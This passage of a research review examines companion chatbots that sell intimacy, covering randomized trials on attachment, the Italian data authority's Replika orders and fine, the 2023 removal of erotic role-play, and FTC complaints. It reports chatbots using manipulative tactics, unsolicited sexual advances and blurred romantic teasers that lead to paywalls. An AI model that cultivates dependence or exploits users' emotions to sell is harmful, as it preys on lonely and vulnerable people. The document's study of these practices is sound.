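In the month-long study, 1,996 UK adults talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. Three things were assigned at random: how relationship-seeking the chatbot was, whether participants discussed their personal lives or UK policy with it, and whether it remembered earlier conversations. Every Friday, participants rated from 0 to 100 their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

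Compared with the relationship-avoiding versions, the relationship-seeking ones raised this measure of separation distress by about six points and people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future by nearly six. But over the weeks, people came to like the relationship-seeking versions less and the more impersonal versions more. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between wanting and liking, a pattern known from research on addiction.

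For about 23% of individual participants, distress at stopping rose while liking fell. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, roughly one more person fell into this group. The main classification used only the direction of each trend, so a participant with two slight changes counted the same as someone who was becoming seriously dependent. The effect of six points out of 100 on one question is also modest.

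The chatbot's manner made no detectable difference to emotional health or loneliness after a month. People felt a little better right after talking to the friendlier versions, but this benefit shrank. The study therefore supports part of Muldoon and Parke's engagement-wellbeing paradox, since attachment grew without a detectable gain in wellbeing. Their full argument would also require a relationship-seeking manner to make people lonelier, which the study did not find.

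Attachment was strongest at the moderate setting of +0.5 and weaker at +1. People seem to dislike a chatbot that is too effusive, much as they disliked Jessie's pleading. A company that wanted attached customers would therefore do better not to make its chatbot as emotional as possible.

At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye and finishing immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants earned nothing for the extra time, but 44% still said goodbye. This share did not differ overall between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of those people, 16% felt more negative about it afterwards.

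People who had used the chatbot for a month were about twice as likely to say goodbye as participants in a companion study who had used it for only one session. This comparison is weaker than the others because the two groups came from separate studies and were not randomly assigned to a single session or a month.

Three features of the trial limit its usefulness as evidence about intimacy escalation. Each person's chatbot kept the same setting all month, so the trial compared levels of closeness but didn't test the effect of increasing it. The steering vector also made the model much more flattering, so some of the attachment may be a response to flattery. And the chatbot was built to be a warm general assistant, with no romantic scenes or sexual content.

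### Heavier use, loneliness and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the AI or problematic use, although the trial is often cited as evidence that chatbots make people lonely.

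People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more because they had fewer others to talk to. A third factor, such as losing a job, could have caused both the heavy use and the loneliness. The researchers randomly assigned people to groups but did not assign how much they used the chatbot, so this finding is a correlation and can't separate cause from effect any better than a survey of the same people could.

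The null result counts against the view that any warm or personal chatbot will quickly make its users dependent. But the trial may have missed small effects, and a more engaging voice is a mild change compared with a character that declares its love.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to three weeks of either the commercial companion Replika or a game without AI, to measure effects on their social lives. This design can isolate the effect of having the app, but not the effect of Replika's flirting or subscription offers, because everyone who used the app received the whole product.

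### Experiments that ask about payment

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring how much people would pay for a chatbot's manner. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which, then state the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, up to $10. Two of the versions had extra training on people's ratings of chatbot replies. Participants bid 33 and 43 cents a week more for these than for the standard version.

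The two trained versions were more relationship-seeking, but they were also more flattering, more specific and longer-winded, so the bids may not show that closeness itself is worth about $1.40 to $1.90 a month. Specific replies predicted people's ratings much better than relationship-seeking ones did. The bids were also hypothetical, so nobody had to pay what they bid.

*PRISM-X* gives another reason not to use engagement as a proxy for revenue. The version a person wrote to first, or wrote to most, was their stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time. Their ratings and bids agreed 72% of the time.

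*Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) describes an experiment on payment options. It randomly assigned 306 US adults to choose either between a free plan and a $20 monthly subscription, or among those two and a plan with advertising. The plans were for an AI search service, which had no character for participants to become attached to.

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to see a romantic or sexual teaser before a paywall and then measured their spending. The claim that teasers raise spending therefore rests on economic reasoning, the design of some apps and users' accounts.

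### An experiment that could test the sales pattern

Such an experiment would have to separate the effect of flirtation from that of curiosity, because people who buy after a flirtatious message with a blurred picture may want the romance or may simply want to see what is under the blur. Researchers could do this by randomly assigning people to four groups.

| Group | What happens before the offer |
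|---|---|
| Friendly, nothing hidden | The character chats about the user's day |
| Friendly, with a blurred picture | The same, and the character sends a blurred picture of its garden |
| Romantic, nothing hidden | The character flirts |
| Romantic, with a blurred picture | The character flirts and sends a blurred picture of itself, fully clothed |

Every group would then see the same offer at the same point, for example a week of longer chats and unblurred pictures for $3. If both blurred pictures sold equally well, curiosity would be the better explanation. If flirtation raised sales even with nothing hidden, closeness itself would explain some of the purchases. If the romantic picture sold more than the other results would predict, that would suggest that curiosity and closeness reinforce each other.

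A paywall experiment could use the conversations in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) as a template. In that study, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics at fixed points. The chatbot generated its own wording each time, so the conversations sounded natural, and each tactic led to a choice that the researchers could record. Human coders then checked whether the tactic had appeared. A paywall experiment would need the same check, because a character may not flirt when it is meant to, or may flirt when it is meant only to be friendly.

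The results also show why asking people whether they felt pressured would not be enough, so spending has to be the main measure, with people's opinions as a supplement. Four in five participants did not flag any manipulative messages. Without warnings, people followed 72% of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations. A warning at the right moment cut this to 54%, although it did not make people significantly more aware of the manipulation.

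The money would have to be real. Each participant could receive $20 to keep or spend, though people tend to spend money more freely when they have just been given it. A smaller group could bid real money using the method that *PRISM-X* used with hypothetical payments. A participant names the highest price they would pay, and a computer then draws a price at random. Someone who bids $4 buys the week for $2.50 if the computer draws $2.50, and buys nothing if it draws $5. The bid affects whether the person buys but not the price, so their best strategy is to bid what the week is worth to them.

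The experiment should last at least a month, because a teaser that increases subscriptions in the first week may reduce them in the second. Researchers could record renewals, total spending and loneliness, and offer a refund after a week. Many refunds would suggest that buyers were unhappy with their subscriptions, even if the teaser sold many of them.

At real conversion rates, the study would need about 3,800 people in each group, or more than 15,000 in all, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%. If participants with $20 to spend bought much more often, so that the rise was, say, from 20% to 30%, about 290 per group would be enough. Testing whether flirtation and blurring reinforce each other would take more people in either case.

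### Ethical limits

Consent is the hardest problem. The complaints about Replika came from people who had not asked for sexual advances, and researchers cannot ethically subject volunteers to them without warning. But if the consent form mentions sexual pictures, they will surprise nobody, and people who would have objected will not take part. A defensible compromise is to tell adults beforehand that the character may flirt and try to sell them things, keep the content non-explicit, and let them turn off the romance. The results would then apply only to romantic teasers. An experiment with explicit teasers could include only adults who already seek out such content.

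Other protections would make the experiment less like the market. A spending limit would hide the few heavy spenders that an app with in-app currency may depend on. Excluding people in a crisis, or with a history of compulsive spending, would remove some of the people teasers might harm most. Returning all the money at the end would be fair, but announcing the refund in advance would mean the purchases weren't real. The researchers would also have to store intimate conversations securely and delete them on request.

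Kirk and colleagues show that close supervision is practical even with thousands of participants. Their chatbot had a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the team, and participants received a weekly debriefing. A paywall study could add a rule to stop any version that caused clear distress.

A company could run a simpler test on its own app by switching off existing teasers for a random half of new users. This would avoid the worst of the consent problem because nobody would face more pressure than before. If the conversion rates were 2% and 3%, fewer than 8,000 sign-ups would be enough to detect the difference.

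## Italy's action against Replika and the removal of erotic role-play

In early February 2023, Luka switched off erotic role-play in Replika for all users at once, without warning. It is the best-documented case of a companion company withdrawing sexual content that customers had paid for. At about the same time, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. The Italian documents do not support interpreting the two events together as a regulator's ban on paid chatbot sex.

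### The emergency order of February 2023

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on how organizations may use information about people. It acted after journalists tested Replika and reported risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Its *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) is an emergency order that the Garante's president signed alone, under a procedure for cases too urgent to wait for the full board.

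Users had to give only a name, an email address and a gender to open an account. Nothing blocked users who then told the chatbot they were children. The app stores rated Replika for people over 17, while its terms of service allowed teenagers from 13 to use it with a parent's permission. The authority also noted that several app store reviewers had complained of sexually inappropriate content.

Luka promoted Replika as a way to improve people's mood and calm their anxiety. The Garante reasoned that a product that acts on mood could increase the risks to fragile users. This is the closest the order comes to a concern about emotional influence, and the Garante did not make it a separate charge.

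The order took effect as soon as Luka received it and gave the company 20 days to report what it had done in response. It applied only to users in Italy and did not require Luka to remove erotic role-play.

### Luka's letters and the decision of June 2023

Luka responded by blocking Replika in Italy. It then wrote several letters asking the authority to lift the order. The authority summarized these letters two years later in its final decision, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). Luka wrote that new users now had to enter a date of birth, and that anyone whose date made them under 18 had to wait before trying again. It also wrote that it had limited sexual conversations to people who were already active users on 1 February 2023.

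In May 2023 the company told the authority that it had put all adult content behind a paywall, "out of reach of minors". In June it proposed two versions for Italy, a free one and a paid one with romantic but not sexual content. It argued that requiring a payment card for the paid version would add an age check.

A card requirement keeps out some minors, although some teenagers have cards or can use a parent's. But it protects minors only from what is behind the paywall. The Replika reviewers who complained of blurred pictures and subscription offers had received the chatbot's advances before paying, so a 15-year-old with a free account could have received them too. Treating payment as an age check also gives companies a safety reason to charge for romance. The authority did not comment on this in its published decision.

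On 22 June 2023 the authority suspended its order on six conditions. Luka had to show Italian users an updated privacy policy before they registered, ask for ages on every registration page, stop rejected minors from entering another birth date, and make it easy for people to object to the use of their data or have it deleted. It also had to submit plans for keeping out under-18s and for letting users report inappropriate content. In July, Luka replied that it had met all six.

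None of the conditions concerned prices, subscription offers or romantic advances towards adults. The reporting tool could help a user who objected to an advance, but the authority later tested it and couldn't tell what happened after a user reported a conversation.

### The €5 million fine

The authority sent Luka formal charges in February 2024. Luka neither answered them nor asked for a hearing. On 10 April 2025, the authority found that the company had broken several GDPR duties. It judged the service as it stood on 2 February 2023, the day of the emergency order.

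| Duty | What it means | What the authority found |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A company needs a lawful reason, such as consent or a contract, for each use of personal data | Luka's privacy policy gave reasons only in general terms, and none for using data to develop its language model |
| Transparency | People must be able to find out, in clear language, what a company does with their data | The policy was only in English, did not make clear that Replika was for adults, and did not state how long Luka kept data |
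| Data minimization | A company may process only the data it needs for its purpose | Luka processed data from minors, although it intended the service only for adults |
| Protection by design | A company must build in safeguards from the start | Luka had no age checks, either at registration or during use |

The Italian authority treated Replika's failure to keep children out as a breach of data minimization. It reasoned that a service for adults does not need any data about children, so everything Replika collected from them was too much.

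The authority dropped a charge about minors' consent because Luka did not offer Replika to minors and so did not need a legal basis for processing their data. It faulted Luka instead for doing nothing to keep minors out.

The age checks Luka had since added still had gaps in 2025. A child who had lied about their age to register could later enter their real birth date in the profile and keep using the app. Someone rejected for being too young could get in by opening a private browser window and entering a different email address, even an invented one. The app asked users to confirm their age only if they said outright that they were under 18. The authority gave Luka 30 days to fix these faults and the remaining problems with its privacy policy.

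The published decision leaves out the section on the penalty. The amount of the fine, €5 million, comes from the Garante's press release *AI*, dated 19 May 2025.

### The training inquiry and the appeal

In the same press release, the authority announced a separate inquiry into how Luka trains the language model behind Replika. It asked the company what kinds of personal data it used, how it had assessed the risks and whether it had anonymized the data. The authority does not appear to have published any findings from this inquiry.

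Luka had already described part of its training process in a May 2023 letter. It fine-tuned its model on users' reactions to messages ("like", "dislike", "love", "funny", "meaningless" or "offensive"), their ratings of whole conversations ("happy", "neutral" or "sad"), and snippets of text that gave context for these reactions. Luka said it first removed names and other identifying details.

This partly shows what feedback Replika's model learned from, at least for 2023. Such ratings could have made the chatbot more flirtatious with everyone. The list doesn't include purchases, so the letter gives no sign that Luka trained Replika to sell. But the list covers only fine-tuning data, not how the company chose which version of the chatbot to release.

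Luka challenged the fine in court. The authority's website still listed the case as pending in May 2026, and no judgment seems to have been published since.

On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the authority's 2024 decision against OpenAI, a ruling that could matter to Luka. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the court decided the case on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged violations.

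Luka also challenged the Garante's jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, a company with its main European base in one EU country answers mainly to that country's authority, and Luka said it had employees in the Netherlands who took part in decisions about data. The Garante rejected this argument because Luka had not named a Dutch company or given an address, and its terms of service mentioned only Delaware and San Francisco. If Luka still has no evidence of a Dutch base, the OpenAI ruling may not help it much.

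### What the fine does not cover

Explicit content mattered in the decision to fine Luka because minors could encounter it. The authority did not consider whether Luka could charge adults for such content, or whether a character could make an advance in order to sell a subscription. The published decision mentions paywalls only where it summarizes letters in which Luka presents them as protection for children.

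The authority also did not rule on manipulation. The GDPR requires companies to process data fairly, and that requirement might cover a case about exploiting what lonely users confide. But the authority discussed fairness only in relation to inaccuracies in the privacy policy. The published decision omits the reasoning behind the size of the fine, so the sexual content may have affected the amount.

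### What Replika sold before the change

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) lists prices of $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year and $299.99 for a lifetime subscription. A subscription included erotic role-play, romantic statuses and voice calls. Silicon UK's news report on the emergency order, *Italian Regulator Bans AI Chatbot Replika Over Data Concerns*, also lists sexting among the paid features.

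Tong reported in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Reuters, March 2023) that Replika had 2 million users, of whom 250,000 paid. That is 12.5% of users at one point in time, including people who had subscribed years earlier, so it is not a conversion rate. If all 250,000 had paid the yearly price, they would have brought in about $17.5 million a year.

Two people who had led the company disagreed about the role of sex in its business. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, told Tong that sexting and role-play were part of the business model, and that the company put more emphasis on such content once it realized this could increase subscriptions. Rodichev had worked there for seven years, so he was in a position to know, but he was running another chatbot company when he spoke to Tong.

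Eugenia Kuyda, the chief executive, denied that Replika had lured users with promises of sex. "We never promised any adult content," she said. In her account, customers had found ways to have conversations that Replika was not built for.

Kuyda confirmed that the company had briefly advertised "NSFW" pictures alongside a short-lived experiment with sending users "hot selfies". She did not consider the pictures sexual, because the characters were not completely naked. Her statement is the clearest evidence that Luka deliberately tried suggestive pictures, and it fits the surge in harassment complaints after the selfie feature arrived in late 2022. She did not say whether the experiment increased sales.

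A company representative told PC Gamer that one poorly made advertisement about romance had run for less than two weeks and would not run again. The reporter, who had seen the campaign himself, thought this understated its size. Romance returned as a theme in the 2024 Facebook advertisements that Namvarpour and colleagues reproduce.

Luka's letters to the Italian authority also complicate Kuyda's account. The company may never have promised adult content, but it told the authority that it had put such content behind a paywall.

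### The removal and the partial return

In early February, users noticed that their companions no longer joined in when a conversation became explicit. The companions changed the subject instead, with lines such as "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." According to PC Gamer, Luka had not announced the change, and a recent update from Kuyda had described only technical improvements.

One user Tong interviewed, a 47-year-old leatherworker named Travis Butterworth, had been with a character called Lily Rose for three years and had "married" her in the app. "Lily Rose is a shell of her former self," he said. He found the isolation hardest, because he didn't know how to tell anyone what he was grieving for. On Reddit, moderators posted links to suicide prevention services.

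Kuyda told Vice on 17 February that unfiltered models were hard to make safe for everyone, and the company insisted that it would not reverse the change. On 24 March it partly reversed it, allowing only people who had signed up before 1 February to return to the earlier version of their companion, including erotic role-play.

Luka continued to sell romantic content. In its May 2023 letter, it told the Garante that it had put this content behind a paywall and turned off explicit content for new users. PC Gamer found that even while erotic role-play was off for everyone, the app soon asked new users to pay for romantic selfies. Replika could therefore still use flirtation to sell subscriptions without offering explicit scenes.

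### Did the Italian order cause the removal?

De Freitas and colleagues write that Luka removed erotic role-play in response to the order. This is plausible because both events fell in the first days of February and the removal addressed the kind of content the authority had complained about. A company facing one European regulator could also reasonably fear others.

Kuyda told Tong that she wanted to set safety standards and that the decision had nothing to do with the Italian ban or investor pressure. She had a reason to say so, because a voluntary decision sounds better than a forced one.

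Two weeks after that interview appeared, Luka listed its restrictions on sexual conversations among the measures it had taken in connection with the order. This does not necessarily contradict her, because the company was asking the authority to lift the order and had good reason to mention every safety measure it could, regardless of what had prompted each one.

The scope of the order makes it less likely that the order alone led Luka to remove erotic role-play. Luka had already blocked Replika in Italy, so it did not need to change the app for subscribers elsewhere in order to comply. The cut-off date for restoring the feature also raises slight doubt. Luka restored it to people who had joined before 1 February, the day before the authority issued its order. The company may simply have picked the first day of the month, but it may also have begun the change before it knew about the order.

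Luka faced other pressures at the same time. In January, Vice had reported on Replika's unwanted sexual advances. Tong describes venture capital firms that avoid anything resembling pornography, and notes that Character.AI raised more than $200 million soon after removing explicit content. Luka was also moving to a new language model and may not have wanted to carry over the old behaviour.

Any of these could have led to a removal in early February, and several may have contributed. Italy's action and the removal each happened only once and almost together, so their timing cannot show whether one caused the other. Dated internal messages or software records from late January could settle the question, but none appear to be public.

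### What users wrote on Reddit

De Freitas and colleagues treat the removal as a natural experiment, a change that researchers did not control but can use to make a comparison. They collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people made in January and February 2023 in Reddit communities with "replika" in their names. They used language models to classify the tone of each post and compared posts from before and after 3 February.

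| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |
| Posts mentioning a mental health problem | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |

The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points on average. In the same weeks of 2022 it had fallen by about one point, so the time of year does not explain the increase. It also fell by four points around the June 2023 "Ask Replika" update, but that comparison is weaker because the update took nothing comparable away from users.

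The researchers also read 100 of the posts that their program had classified as sad. Sixty-five expressed sadness explicitly, 60 connected it with changes in the user's Replika, and 40 described the companion as completely lost. The increase in positive posts was partly misleading, because many of the "joyful" ones were jokes about the update or tips for getting around the filter.

These results leave little doubt that many active users were upset about the change. Like the app store reviews, they can't show what share of Replika's 2 million users felt this way, because people who didn't mind the change had little reason to post. Some users may have welcomed it, since complaints of sexual harassment fell after the removal. The study also counts posts, so one distraught person who wrote every day is counted many times.

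De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their study cannot establish causation. Everyone lost erotic role-play at once, so there was no group of users who kept it for comparison. The Italian ban, press coverage, faulty filters and a growing fear that Luka might change more all came in the same weeks. Some users complained that even ordinary conversation had got worse. De Freitas and colleagues also cite Hanson and Bolthouse, who studied users' posts and observed that people with free accounts, who had never had access to erotic role-play, also felt their companion's personality had changed.

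### Experiments with imagined updates

To test cause and effect, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update to their own companion. They told some that nothing had changed and others that the companion had become cold and rejected attempts to spend time together. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they would mourn the original.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to restore the old version |
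|---|---|---|
| Companion stays the same | 8 | 16 |
| Companion becomes cold | 51 | 39 |

The cold companion raised mourning by more than 40 points, although the description did not mention sex. In another experiment, even an improvement could raise mourning, which reached 40 when the companion could love more than 600 other users at once, compared with 14 when nothing changed.

De Freitas and colleagues explain this as a loss of identity, in which users feel that the original character is gone because it no longer behaves like the one they knew. This fits Andrew McCarroll's complaint to Tong that the person he knew had gone. In a further experiment, people judged that removing erotic role-play from a companion or making it cold changed its identity more than removing its facial expressions did.

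Offering to bring back the old version reduced mourning but did not eliminate it, so Luka's partial restoration probably helped some users without undoing all the damage. But participants were reacting to a few sentences about an imaginary update, and most had no subscription and thought of their companion as a friend.

Users have reacted similarly to other changes, including some unrelated to erotic content. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) reports that De Freitas and colleagues also studied the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5, which some users experienced as the loss of a relationship. It also summarizes a study of 30 disruptions across companion platforms, which found more anxiety, stress, grief and suicide-related language in Reddit posts immediately after the disruptions. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes an earlier study of 58 users of Soulmate,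 a companion app that shut down, which found that the closure could feel like losing a relationship.

### Two readings of the grief

Critics of companion apps can read Replika users' grief as evidence that the product harmed them. On this reading, Luka charged people for partners and spouses, encouraged attachment, and so made them vulnerable to anything the company did later. One user quoted by PC Gamer described his altered companion as a husk that Luka kept alive "to lure me back", and said he was too weak to delete it.

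Some research fits this reading. De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit and found that they felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though not as close as to a close family member. Those with lifetime subscriptions or romantic relationships felt closer to it than other users did. But people who already felt close may have been more willing to buy a lifetime subscription, so the survey doesn't show that selling romance created the attachment.

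Another interpretation is that users lost something good. Another user told the Reddit community that the companion had always been "happy and excited to see me". Many demanded the old version back, which suggests they did not think the product itself had harmed them. People also grieve when a trusted therapist moves away, and their grief does not show that the therapy was harmful.

A second survey, of 120 Replika users, supports the view that they valued the companion as more than a useful product. Respondents imagined losing various things permanently. They expected to be about as disappointed to lose their favourite app as to lose their Replika, but to mourn the Replika more than the app, a favourite brand or a car, and less than a pet. Kuyda helped the researchers post the survey in Replika's official communities, so it probably missed people who had left in anger.

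Strong grief is therefore expected under both readings and can't show which is right. People suffer when they lose a harmful product they depend on, and also when they lose a source of comfort. Both can be true of the same person. In The Debrief's *She Was and Is Pregnant with My Babies*, a report on a study of Replika's romantic users, a 66-year-old man says his Replika transformed his life and that he "cannot live a happy life without" it.

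The reactions to GPT-5 and to the imaginary cold companion weaken the first reading. They show that people can mourn a changed chatbot even when nobody has sold them sex or romance, so the grief of Replika users is not by itself evidence against selling either. It is better evidence against withdrawing them suddenly. Luka gave no notice, and the companion itself refused erotic role-play, so users experienced a change in company policy as rejection by a partner. In the Reddit posts, "rejection" was among the words most strongly associated with negative emotions.

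Luka is also at fault under either reading, because it sold yearly and lifetime subscriptions and then removed one of their main attractions without asking subscribers. A customer can be entitled to a refund whether or not the product was good for them. Posts mentioning refunds outnumbered those mentioning mental health problems by about five to one, though refund complaints are easier to find by keyword search than expressions of despair.

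Researchers would have needed to measure users' wellbeing before the removal and for months afterwards to find out whether Replika had been harming or helping them. If Replika had been harmful, people who lost erotic role-play and moved on should eventually have been better off than before. The Reddit data end in February 2023, when the community was still angry.

The partial restoration offers a better natural experiment than the removal. Someone who joined Replika on 31 January 2023 could later use erotic role-play, while someone who joined a few days later could not. The news from Italy may have changed who signed up, but people who joined shortly before and after the cut-off were probably similar in most ways. Luka could compare the two groups by how many people subscribed, how much they spent and how long they stayed. This would be a rare direct measure of what erotic content was worth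 to a companion company, but Luka does not seem to have published such a comparison.

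## Consumer-protection complaints and companion-chatbot laws

The companion-chatbot laws of California and New York mainly require companies to tell users that the chatbot is not a person and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. They allow an app to flirt with an adult and then charge for the next picture. An adult who objects to the sale has to rely on older, general rules against deceptive and unfair selling. No regulator or court appears to have applied those rules to a companion chatbot's advances.

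### The complaint about Replika

In January 2025, TJLP, the Young People's Alliance and Encode asked the FTC to investigate Luka, the maker of Replika. Two of their allegations describe monetized intimacy escalation. The first, reported in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025), is that a Replika sends a blurred "romantic" image, and clicking on it opens a prompt to buy the premium version. The second is that characters send messages about upgrading at especially emotional or sexual moments.

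Some Replika reviewers described blurred images like those in the allegation, so it is credible at least for 2022 and early 2023. The allegation about timing is more serious and harder to prove. A company that waited for an emotional moment before making an offer would be exploiting that moment, but a filter on sexual keywords could produce offers at sexual moments by accident. Luka's code and logs could show whether the timing was deliberate.

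Much of the complaint concerns advertising. According to TJLP, Luka promised therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence, misstated scientific research and ran testimonials from nonexistent users. The groups also dispute its claims about language teaching and financial coaching. These allegations are easier to check, because a lawyer can compare an advertisement with the study it cites. The FTC could win a case on them without deciding whether a blurred picture is a lawful way to sell a subscription.

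Encode cites the federal ban on unfair or deceptive trade practices as its legal basis, which has two tests. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test requires proof that the company meant to mislead or harm anyone, which helps complainants when the source of a chatbot's advance is unclear.

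Deception is harder to show for the chatbot's design, because Replika's users generally know they are talking to software. Unfairness may fit better. Chow cites a 2023 study in which Replika's characters gave presents and started conversations about confessing love, and users became attached in as little as two weeks. A user who is attached by the time the price appears is less free to refuse it. Luka could answer that anyone can close a subscription screen, and that a clearly stated price of $70 is not a substantial injury. But the FTC can count a small loss to many people as substantial.

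Luka did not respond to Chow's requests for comment. Kuyda had earlier answered criticism of Replika by saying that a company cannot account for everything people say in a chat, but that does not explain why a picture would lead to a payment screen.

The FTC has no duty to act on such a complaint, and it does not appear to have announced any action on this one. Chow doubted that it would act. Andrew Ferguson, who had just become the agency's chairman, had written in September 2024 that regulators should avoid creating "categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". No court has tested the groups' allegations.

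### What the FTC asked seven chatbot companies

In September 2025, under Ferguson, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It did not include Luka or the makers of Chai, Linky or Nomi. The FTC issued the orders under a power to conduct wide-ranging studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose, so receiving one does not mean that a company is under suspicion.

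The announcement emphasizes children and teenagers, but the questions in the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* cover much more. The order covers the period from January 2022 and gives companies 45 days to reply under oath. Several questions require figures that are missing from the public evidence.

| Subject | What the companies have to provide |
|---|---|
| Income | Monthly revenue and profit for each companion product, with revenue split by source and by users' age group |
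| Engagement and income | Any link the company has drawn between how much people use the product and how much it earns, with the related research |
| Growth | Features designed or likely to make chat sessions longer or more frequent |
| Heavy use | Minutes per day for the median user and for users at the 75th and 95th percentiles |
| Sexual content | How the company decided what to allow, how it trained the chatbot, and how common sexual replies are |

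The question linking engagement to income is the most useful. A company that had worked out whether an extra hour of chat brings in more subscriptions would have to include that analysis in its answer. This would replace much of the guesswork about whether engagement and revenue are related.

The revenue questions cover totals by source, such as subscriptions and in-app purchases, so the answers would probably not isolate the income from sexual or romantic features. xAI's answers would come closest to doing so, because Ani has relationship levels.

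The FTC does not appear to have published a report from the study. Its previous study of this kind, on social media and video streaming companies, ran from December 2020 to September 2024. Any report may be less detailed than the companies' answers, because the FTC releases confidential business information only in combined or anonymous form.

A separate investigation began in the summer of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) relays reports by CBS News and ABC News that the FTC was investigating possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies. Neither outlet described the conduct, so nothing public connects this investigation with companion chatbots or selling intimacy.

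State authorities have gone further with one of the seven, Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI. The company is in bankruptcy, and in October 2026 a coalition of 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the case. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says that an investigation by several states identified potential violations of consumer-protection and privacy law. The states are concerned about what a buyer might do with users' private chats and whether it would drop the company's voluntary restrictions on minors, but the announcement does not mention sales tactics.

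### Match.com and the message from an admirer

The FTC has more experience with human dating sites than with companion chatbots. In 2019 it sued Match Group, which owns Match.com and Tinder. People with free Match.com accounts could not read or answer messages. When another account contacted them, Match sent an email that read "You caught his eye" and invited them to subscribe to find out who it was.

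The FTC alleged that millions of these notices came from accounts Match had already flagged as probable frauds. Match held back emails from such accounts when the recipient was a paying subscriber, but let them trigger advertisements to people who had not yet paid. Match's analysis, as the complaint describes it, found that between June 2016 and May 2018 people bought 499,691 subscriptions within 24 hours of receiving an advertisement about a fraudulent message, or about 20,800 a month.

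This is one of the few public figures on purchases that followed a romantic teaser. It shows that a company can count sales after a teaser, but not how many subscriptions the teasers caused, since some recipients would have paid anyway. The different treatment of free and paying users would also point to a deliberate sales trigger in a companion app.

In March 2022 a federal court in Texas dismissed the FTC's claims about the notices, citing Section 230, a US law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. According to Advertising Law Updates' *Court Says Section 230 Immunity Bars Certain FTC False Advertising Claims*, the court held that the harmful material was the message from the other account, and that Match's automatic email was a neutral tool for passing it on. The docket on PacerMonitor shows that the court dismissed the claims with prejudice, which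 means the FTC could not bring them again in that court.

Match paid $14 million in August 2025 to settle the remaining claims in the FTC's suit. According to the FTC, the settlement covers a misleading six-month guarantee, the suspension of customers who disputed charges, and a difficult cancellation process. Chen and Hiniker's presentation of the order as a response to "fake love" teasers is therefore misleading. Bloomberg Law's *Match Group to Pay $14 Million to Resolve FTC Deception Suit* (2025) quotes the company as admitting no liability. The case is a precedent for how a regulator might describe a romantic teaser, but no court ruled that the teasers were unlawful.

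The Section 230 defence that worked for Match would probably be weaker for a companion app. When an app's own model writes the flirtatious message and its own software blurs the picture, no other user has supplied the content. An app with user-made characters has a better argument because users supply some of the content, such as the greetings that creators write for their characters on Character.AI. Kieserman and colleagues found no consensus among Character.AI users about whether the platform, the creator or the user is responsible for unwanted replies. US courts have not settled how far Section 230 protects text that a company's model generates.

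### Admirers that the company invented

A less famous case, the FTC's 2014 settlement with JDI Dating, is closer to companion chatbots. JDI was an English company with 18 dating websites. New users of its free plan soon received romantic messages but had to pay $10 to $30 a month to reply. The messages almost always came from "Virtual Cupids", fake profiles that JDI's computers ran. Only a tiny "VC" symbol identified them. The FTC (2014) also noted that free members had to upgrade to see a picture at full size, which is very similar to having to pay to unblur a selfie.

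JDI had created the admirers itself, so it could not blame other users for them. The settlement required it to pay $616,165 in refunds and to tell potential members clearly that they would hear from virtual profiles, not real people.

The government's case against Sendit, a messaging app for teenagers, follows the same pattern. The FTC says the app's operator generated messages such as "would you ever get with me?", then sold a subscription for up to $9.99 a week that promised to reveal the sender. The FTC calls this unfair as well as deceptive when the targets were children and teenagers. It still listed the case as pending in November 2025.

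| Case | Who produced the romantic message | What payment was supposed to unlock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| JDI Dating | The company's computers | A reply, or a full-size picture | Settlement in 2014 |
| Match | Other accounts, many of them suspected frauds | The sender's name and message | Court dismissed the claims about the teasers in 2022 |
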